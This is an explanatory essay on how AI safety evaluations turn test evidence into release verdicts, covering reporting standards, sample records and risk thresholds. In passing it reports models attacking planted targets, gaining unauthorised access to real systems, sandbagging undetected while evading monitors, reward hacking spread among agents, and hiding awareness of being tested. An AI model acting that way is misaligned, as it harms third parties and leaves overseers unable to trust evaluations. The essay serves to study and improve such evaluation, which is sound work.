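# Separating safety evidence from safety verdicts in AI evaluation

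## Evidence, thresholds and verdicts in AI safety evaluation

AI safety evaluations are tests that help people judge whether an AI model could cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run them, often before a company trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. A test produces a result, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, and someone then has to decide whether the model is safe enough for the next step. Separating safety evidence from safety verdicts means writing them down separately. The evidence is what the testers observed and how they obtained it, stated so that another person could interpret it. The verdict is a judgement about whether the model is safe enough for a stated action. People who disagree about the verdict can then work from the same evidence.

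### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. The usual subjects are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy, roughly the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the methods by whether they test the model alone or its effect on people who use it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, shows whether the model can produce a given output. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with and without the model's help, which gives evidence about whether that output would be useful to a bad actor. Because testers don't carry out real attacks, both methods measure stand-ins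 for harm, such as accuracy on virology questions or the time a person saves in drawing up a plan.

Results also depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skill. It later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72 (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

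An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its model Astra for release, describes one example. Earlier that year, AI agents had broken into the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. Such a result is harder to interpret if the model recognised the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models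 now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

### How safety frameworks turn results into actions

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Many of them had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

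Most frameworks work through if-then rules. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in a post on its own policy. If a model becomes skilled enough in biology to help make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as meaning that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as meaning that it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Some frameworks also set conditions for halting development plans. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts eight such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of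 Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

These lines are capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a given reviewer would refuse the action. The Seoul wording concerns intolerable risk, while the company rules are mostly about ability, so connecting the two requires an estimate of how much harm a given ability would lead to.

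### Four layers between a test and a decision

There are many steps between a score and a decision, as an invented case shows. A company gives a new model, K, fifty tasks in which it must break into a practice computer network. Testers supply standard hacking tools and allow ten attempts at each task. K completes six tasks, none of them among the fifteen hardest, and the company announces that K is safe to release.

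| Layer | In the case of K | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | K completed 6 of 50 tasks and none of the 15 hardest | The tools, the ten attempts, the scoring |
| Inference about the model | K cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own | The tasks resemble real networks, and the testers drew out K's full ability |
| Estimate of risk in the world | Release would raise the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack by less than 1 in 1,000 | Who would use K, what attackers can already do, how well the safeguards work |
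| Verdict | K is safe enough to release | How much added risk the company will accept, and for what benefit |

More practice networks would make the inference about K more precise but would provide little evidence about who is likely to misuse it. Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too high.

Companies already make some of these distinctions in their own procedures. The risk reports required by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put factual information about tests and safeguards and risk analysis under separate headings. The analysis includes an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise has a separate "risk acceptance determination" after the company has assessed the remaining risk.

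OpenAI's decision on Astra shows most of the layers in a real case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known software flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, testers built another set from twenty more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two that were previously unknown. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

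OpenAI inferred from these observations that Astra met the Critical threshold. On safeguards, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's verdict was to release the model, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The risk estimate is the hard part to find. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and "sufficiently" combines the amount of remaining risk with a judgement that it is tolerable. Readers with a different threshold have no figure to compare with it. The threshold may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework, and a revised framework can change the verdict on a model even if its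 test results stay the same.

### What a bare verdict hides

If the company in the invented case had published only its last sentence, that K is safe to release, a reader could not tell why the company thought so. K might have failed nearly every task. K might have done well, and the company might have reasoned, generously, that practice networks are easier than real ones. Or the company might expect a few serious attacks and tolerate more risk than the reader does. An outsider would respond to the first case by checking the results, to the second by challenging the argument, and to the third by asking who gave the company the right to accept that risk for everyone else.

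Publishing scores beside a verdict is not enough if the reasoning that connects them is missing. Stein-Perlman examined the four biology tests for OpenAI's model o3. On three of them, the results matched or substantially beat those of human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It did not explain how the scores led to this conclusion, or which scores would have changed it. Stein-Perlman thought the results looked more like evidence for dangerous ability than against it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but outsiders could see only the scores and the verdict.

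A bare verdict can also make a model look more dangerous than the evidence shows. Anthropic put its stricter safeguards on some models as a precaution, but a reader told only about the safeguards could conclude that it had found the models dangerous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and admits that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by others.

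Summary labels lose detail in a similar way. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the "medium" risk rating that OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o for persuasion. The rating combined two findings, that the model's text had marginally crossed the threshold from low to medium risk and that its voice had stayed at low.

### Disagreements that someone can settle

A disagreement is useful when reviewers can tell which of the four layers it concerns, because they can then investigate it or decide it. If one reviewer would release K and another objects because they think ten attempts were too few, the company can allow a hundred and count again. If the objector thinks real networks are easier to attack than practice ones, a trial on copies of real networks would help. But both reviewers may accept the same estimate of 1 in 1,000 and disagree about whether it is too high. Another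 test would not help them then, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose. Reviewers who only repeat "safe" and "unsafe" cannot know which kind of disagreement they have.

Even when reviewers agree on a verdict, their evidence should be considered separately, because it may differ. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to Stein-Perlman's post, describes two ways to argue that a system is safe, by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even with them. Within a few months in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all moved from the first argument to the second for biological weapons. Two reviewers of K might both approve its release, one because K is a poor hacker and the other because its filters are good. If a thief then copies the model and removes the filters, only the reviewer who relied on them has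 reason to change the verdict.

Evidence, thresholds and verdicts are not fully separate. A company that tests for hacking but not for fraud has already judged which harms matter most. Still, a reviewer who disagrees can point to that choice, which a verdict alone would not reveal.

### Two premises behind claims of safety

Arguments that infer safety from test results often depend on two premises, set out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The first, which can be called the inability premise, is that a model that does not show an ability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The second, the warning premise, is that testers will see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones develop.

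Google's policy is close to the inability premise. If a model reaches none of the capability levels in its framework, Google deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google thus moves directly from an inference about the model to a verdict about its risk.

Success in testing shows more about a model's ability than failure does, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much, while one that fails may have been set up badly. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which scored 5% in the original test on a benchmark of exploiting a common memory flaw called a buffer overflow. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it scored 71% on one attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) also cites work by METR on certain multi-step tasks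 in which elicitation made much more difference than the version of the model. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish measured ability as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

Models can also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This is evidence of what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, a low score from such a model now needs more supporting evidence.

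Barnett and Thiergart accept that the inability premise could still hold for human misuse in principle, provided that testers are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations at the time met the condition. They think the premise is much weaker for a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

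The warning premise matters because companies test at intervals, and models improve in between. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a dangerous level of ability before a model can reach it unobserved, and calls the margin a safety buffer. This works only if the time between the precursor and the dangerous ability is longer than the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could fail. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor too quickly, or both may arrive together because of a single improvement, such as a better elicitation method. In the change log to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the buffer it had promised, and that its techniques in 2024 could not predict one confidently. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts, and judged the risk minimal at the time.

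Astra gives the premise limited support. OpenAI had rated earlier models High for hacking, which was a kind of warning. But Astra itself prompted OpenAI's announcement about possible Critical ability, and less than four weeks later it was found to have reached that threshold. For misuse, a warning that late can be enough, because a company can still hold back a finished model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that misalignment leaves less room for late warnings, since a model working against its developers could do its damage during training or internal use, before the tests meant to catch it.

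## What an evaluation record must contain

An evaluation record fully describes one evaluation, including the model version, the setup, the tasks, the results, their uncertainty and any known flaws, in enough detail for an outsider to reach a different view from the developer's. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats AI evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. A good record documents fully what the researchers measured, so that readers can judge for themselves which claims it supports.

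Many of the fields below come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability. It is designed for the reports that companies publish with their models. Much of it would also suit tests of hacking or other abilities.

### The threat and the model

The record should start with the specific threat that the test addresses, because "biological risk" is too vague. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) requires the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would matter. Its sample entry describes a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Specialised laboratory technique is probably a major obstacle for them, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. The test would be much less relevant to a state weapons programme whose staff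 already have the skills.

A test may also differ from the threat in ways that readers can see only if the record describes the tasks. In some biology tests, a model has to find errors that testers have inserted into published protocols. Batalis points out that success at this is not direct evidence that the model could help someone whose own experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but readers need to know the task to judge how much.

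The exact model version matters because companies often test a model before they have finished training it, and the earlier version may be less capable than the one they release. If testers used only an earlier version, STREAM requires an estimate of the difference for full credit.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were active during testing. A model that answers only 5% of questions about weapons correctly may lack the knowledge, or its safety training may have taught it to refuse. The difference matters once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models before adding safeguards, to measure what the models can do, and again afterward, to measure how well the safeguards work. At the time, most companies reported only one of the two results. Reporting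 only the results with safeguards can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

A model sometimes scores higher with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. The training that removed the other version's refusals may also have damaged its abilities, so testers need results from both versions to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do.

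### Elicitation and the number of attempts

The elicitation field should list the prompts, tools, supporting software, any extra training, and the limits on time and output. "Custom fine-tuning", meaning extra training for the test, is not very informative unless the company also describes the data and method. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies fail to bring out their models' full abilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall is.

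The record should list the number of attempts separately, since nobody could have worked out Google DeepMind's recalculated score of about 0.72 from its original 0.15. On a pass-or-fail task, if a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

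A record should give the score for a single attempt as well as for several, and explain how the testers picked the best answer. Which score is more relevant depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a computer can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, and try again if it hasn't, but a novice with eight different laboratory protocols may have no way of telling which one is right.

A model's score can depend heavily on these choices. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software, and reaches 63.7% with higher resource limits and the best of five answers. Human experts in the same text average 62%, so the model scores well below them or about level with them, depending on the test conditions.

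### Tasks, grading and human comparison

The record should give the number of tasks, their format and at least one example, with a note on whether the example is typical. If testers used only part of a longer test, they should explain how they chose it. Format alone can change what a score means. Batalis gives the example that many people who could not name the capital of Laos could recognise it in a list of four cities. For its model o3, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader unaware of it would compare the score with results from an easier version.

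Open-ended answers need graders, and graders make mistakes. For human graders, the record should state their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. For an AI grader, it should name the model and report any check of its grades against those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised models from their own family and marked them more generously. Graders can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct answer because it uses different units.

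A human baseline shows how people perform on the same tasks. Companies have described models as scoring "above human average" without making clear which humans they meant. The record must state how many people took part, their qualifications, the time and tools they had, and any incentives they had to do well. Poorly motivated experts set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

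When a baseline is too expensive or legally difficult to obtain, testers can compare the model with a stronger one already in use. But if every developer does this, each new model may look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of ability keeps rising.

### Uncertainty, missing runs and results that would change the conclusion

In the earlier example, the invented model K completed 6 of 50 hacking tasks, or 12%. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 24%. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about K because one has the low end in mind and the other the high end, and a larger sample would help both. STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs behind it. McCaslin and colleagues also expect the highest score to be informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more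 than the average.

The score may also leave out some runs. Software crashes, a model gets stuck, or testers notice a faulty task and start again. Each exclusion may have a good reason, but testers who decide what to exclude after seeing the results can shift the score without intending to. STREAM has no criterion for abandoned runs, although it requires a note of any problems that affected the people in a human baseline. Its closest criterion requires developers to report results under alternative test conditions, or to state that there were none, partly to discourage selective reporting. STREAM also mentions that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model on general benchmarks to get a favourable result, and that the same could happen in safety testing. A complete record would give the number of runs started, the number counted and the reason for each exclusion.

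Before the test, testers should also write down which results would change their conclusion. In STREAM's sample text, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and a reason to test further. OpenAI's biology results for o3 lacked such a statement. Filing the statement with an outside body makes it harder to change the threshold later. Testers can do all this without giving a safety verdict, because the statement concerns what a score shows about the model.

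### How the STREAM standard works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, a sample task |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of tasks, source of the answer key, graders and their agreement |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model versions, active safeguards, efforts to bring out full ability |
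| Performance | 3 | Main scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and the conditions behind them, or a substitute |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have overturned them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

Not all of the criteria apply to every test. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet only twenty, because the ones about graders and missing baselines don't apply.

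The standard grew out of an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. Three lead authors extended the checklist separately and then merged their drafts, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people also used a late draft to score two published reports, to see whether their scores would be similar. The standard is based partly on the much older reporting checklists for clinical trials.

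A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it meets the criteria in full. The information also has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

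A detailed description of a biology test could help someone make a weapon, so STREAM allows companies to leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. For a sample task, the company can black out the pathogen and the method while still showing the length and difficulty of the answer. Readers must rely on someone else's judgement of the hidden details, but they know that details were withheld and who has seen them.

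A high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe, because a company could run a poor test, describe its faults openly and get full marks. But STREAM's interpretation criteria require the developer to state its conclusion about the level of risk and how that conclusion affected its decisions, so a report that follows the standard includes something close to a verdict. A company could keep the evidence separate from the verdict by putting the risk level and the decision in another document. The record should include the conditions that would have overturned an inference and any disagreements about what the results mean. One of STREAM's sample entries describes three members of an eight-person team who objected to the majority's reading, each for a different reason that an outsider could investigate.

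### Summary cards and a database of missing settings

STREAM covers a single subject in depth, whereas *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all of a model's evaluations. It reviews 68 papers and sorts the problems with evaluation reports into three kinds: results that others cannot reproduce, reports that people cannot find or understand, and claims that nobody can effectively challenge. The card lists the languages and input types that the developer tested, along with each benchmark's score, metric and prompting style, and has a space for outside risk assessments. Developers should also publish a procedure for disputing their claims.

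Blanks on a card can be informative. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, lists eleven ability scores, six without a metric, and has an empty safety section. But the cards have no fields for sample size, uncertainty or active safeguards. They would be more useful for choosing a model than for assessing a dangerous ability.

Despite its similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents something quite different, a public database that collects results from existing sources so that evaluators don't have to fill in another form. It traces each score to the tasks that produced it. For example, it shows that a score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH came from the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The database flags missing information but gives no grades or pass marks.

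Reuel and colleagues used it to examine about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They checked for a few basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as maximum output length and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. For tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, the evaluation plan and its limits were missing in every case. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

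These figures describe what is in the database, and some of it comes from leaderboards and automatic converters. A setting that a developer published elsewhere may therefore count as missing. The gaps still make it hard to explain conflicting results. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of the differences may be chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sample size. Others may come from the setup, and readers can't distinguish the two without the settings.

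### What alignment evaluations need in addition

Ability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do. Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm and of how severe that harm would be. A user may ask outright for self-harm instructions, or may innocently ask for the right drug dose and be harmed by a bad answer. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests that someone built, so the comparison can be no better than those tests.

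The record therefore needs to define the behaviour being tested. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. Sabotage is harder to define. An agent may write faulty code by mistake, or write it on purpose and admit it. Testers who define sabotage differently would get different counts from the same runs.

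Transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and did, let other people apply their own definitions. They can also reveal events the testers were not looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases, found by reviewing old transcripts, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

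Control conditions help to explain a result of zero. A model that does nothing wrong may have declined an opportunity to misbehave, or may never have noticed it. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to make the scenarios in Petri, its automated alignment testing tool, more realistic. Several models then took harmful actions on their own initiative less often. Researchers who read the transcripts thought part of this drop probably came from the test rather than better behaviour, because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed or ignored them.

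nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, made a broader criticism of the alignment tests in the system card for Claude 4, the document that Anthropic published with the model. A deceptive model, nostalgebraist argued, could have produced the same results. So could a model whose good behaviour breaks down under pressure from a determined user. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 was deceptive, but found little in the card to support that doubt.

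A likelihood ratio makes this criticism precise. It is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If an honest model always passes a test and a deceptive one would pass 95% of the time, the ratio for a pass is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so a pass is very weak evidence of honesty. The ratio rises to 10 if a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time. Testers can roughly estimate a deceptive model's pass rate by running the test on a model trained or instructed to misbehave. A model that misbehaves without such training or instructions may be harder to catch, so the estimate could be too low and make a pass seem like stronger evidence than it is.

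A deceptive model might pass an evaluation because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how closely Petri's transcripts resembled real use in tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn a high score without doing what its users wanted. Giving Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the unrealistic tests had not distorted the earlier results, though the improved transcripts could still often be distinguished from real use.

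Testers can also count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a low count is weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, models increasingly recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic accidentally trained two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning, and the post suggests this may have taught them to leave out thoughts about being tested. A record should therefore state how the testers looked for awareness as well as how often they found it.

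### A specimen record

Suppose K's developer also tests whether the model sabotages its work as a coding agent. In 300 runs, nobody observes any sabotage. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A coding agent secretly damages the work of the company using it |
| Behaviour counted | A deliberate change that weakens the code and that K does not disclose; honest mistakes do not count |
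| Model | K, version of 2 March, two days of training before the final version |
| Safeguards | Safety training on, live monitoring off |
| Tasks | 30 coding tasks, ten runs each, with one planted opportunity for sabotage per task |
| Elicitation | Standard coding tools, up to 200 steps per run, no instruction to sabotage |
| Result | No observed sabotage in 300 runs |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit on the rate of observed sabotage: 1% if all runs are independent, 9.5% if the ten runs of a task always turn out alike |
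| Grading | An AI grader read all transcripts; two engineers checked 60 and agreed with it each time |
| Control | In 30 extra runs, K followed an instruction to sabotage every time; the grader caught 24 |
| Opportunity noticed | K opened the relevant file in 262 of the 300 runs |
| Comparison | No human baseline; the previous model committed sabotage in 4 of 300 runs |
| Runs left out | 312 started; 12 crashed and testers replaced them; no sabotage in the partial transcripts |
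| Evaluation awareness | K mentioned a possible test in 41 runs; no measure of unstated awareness |
| What would change the inference | Registered in advance: one confirmed case would show that K sometimes commits sabotage in this setting; fewer than 20 catches in the control would void the test |
| Details withheld | Wording of the planted opportunities; a government institute has read them and confirms the description |

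The 1% limit is the rate at which 300 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. A sceptical reader can recalculate it from the other entries. Counting only the 262 runs in which K opened the relevant file, and allowing for a grader that misses one case in five, raises the limit to about 1.4%. A reader who thinks the ten runs of each task are near-copies would start from 9.5% instead of 1%. The record has no field for whether K is safe to use, because that would be a verdict.

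## How different risk thresholds turn one result into different verdicts

The specimen record lists no sabotage in 300 runs of the invented model K. Two reviewers could accept all of it and still disagree about releasing K, because one expects far more damage from a mistaken release than the other does. Decision theory offers a simple rule for how that difference should affect their verdicts.

### A rule for withholding a model

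Suppose that K is either dangerous or safe, and a reviewer has to release it or withhold it. Let *p* be the probability that K is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss *L*, and withholding a safe one causes a loss *B*, mostly the benefits that people would have had from using it. The other two outcomes cost nothing in this simple version. The expected loss is then *pL* from releasing K and (1 − *p*)*B* from withholding it, so the reviewer should withhold K when

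*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the reviewer's risk threshold. Ruth, a hypothetical reviewer, thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. With *L* = 99*B*, her threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Her colleague Omar thinks it would be nine times as bad, so his threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Ruth would therefore withhold up to 99 safe models to stop one dangerous one, and Omar up to nine.

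The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applied it to the choice between treating a patient, testing further and doing nothing. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and harm is what a healthy patient suffers from it. Withholding a model corresponds to treating a patient, so the two formulas differ only in notation.

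A threshold depends on facts as well as values, because *L* is only the loss that withholding K would prevent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but has a 1% risk of an equally harmful side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for people whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%. Similarly, Ruth might come to believe that a rival will soon release a model like K, so that withholding K would prevent only a tenth of the harm. Her threshold would then rise from 1% to about 9%, close to Omar's, even though she would still think the harm just as bad.

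### Disagreeing about priors or about thresholds

A reviewer's view of K before the test can be written as prior odds. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of a result gives the new odds. Suppose K fails an alignment evaluation that dangerous models fail five times as often as safe ones, so the ratio is 5. If Ruth and Omar both started with odds of 1 to 99 that K is dangerous, their new odds are 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. Ruth would withhold K and Omar would release it. If they had both started with odds of 1 to 9, their new odds would be 5 to 9, or about 36%, and both would withhold it.

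They can also split because they have different priors. Suppose Omar persuades Ruth to adopt his 10% threshold, but Ruth begins with odds of 1 to 9 because earlier models in K's family misbehaved, while Omar begins with 1 to 99. After the failed test Ruth is at 36% and Omar at 4.8%, so she withholds K and he releases it, just as they did when only their thresholds differed. The same would happen with any other test result. The rule can be rewritten as withholding K when

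prior odds × likelihood ratio × *L*/*B* > 1,

and Ruth's product is eleven times Omar's in both cases. Nobody could tell from their verdicts which disagreement they had, however many tests they ran.

Disagreements about priors and about thresholds still call for different responses. Ruth and Omar can investigate their priors by studying how earlier models behaved, and their probabilities should converge as they share more evidence. No test result would bring their thresholds together, though a strong one can lead them to the same verdict anyway. If both start from odds of 1 to 99, a ratio above 11 would lead even Omar to withhold K, and a ratio below 1 would satisfy even Ruth. They may also disagree about the ratio itself, for example if only one of them thinks a deceptive model would pass the test. If each of them writes down a prior, a ratio for each possible result and a threshold before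 the test, they can see afterwards where they differ.

### What 300 clean runs can rule out

If K sabotages a share *r* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials with no adverse events. For 300 runs, this gives the 1% in K's record. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. Such low rates can matter for a widely used model. If K carried out a million coding tasks a day, a sabotage rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand acts of sabotage a day.

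The probability that K's rate is below 1% depends on the reviewer's prior, so the limit doesn't show that it is 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a likelihood ratio for clean results, comparing an unacceptable rate of harm with an acceptable one half as high. For 300 clean runs and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^300, or about 0.22. A reviewer who gave the unacceptable rate a 10% chance of being the true one would lower that to 2.4%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86, and the 10% falls only to 8.7%. So 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence against sabotage at a rate of 1%, but very little evidence against sabotage at a rate of 0.1%.

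How much a single failure matters also depends on the failure rate considered unacceptable. Kaur finds that with 520 test prompts, a result with no failures is stronger evidence than one failure if that rate is 1%, but one failure is stronger evidence if the rate is below about 0.13%.

A test needs far fewer runs if it sharply separates dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. A high attack success rate is not enough, because a campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence.

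The 1% limit for K holds only if the runs are independent, resemble real use, and would have gone the same way if K had been certain that nobody was testing it. Independence is doubtful even among repeated runs of the same task, which is why the specimen includes a second limit of 9.5%. The behavior of agents that work together could be even less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents who rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. K worked alone in its 300 runs, so they provide little evidence of how it would behave in a group.

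K's runs covered 30 tasks and lasted at most 200 steps, so they would not show sabotage that appears only in longer projects during real use. For drug trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Running each prompt only a few times can also hide failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples of a prompt, then rose and settled only after more repetitions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

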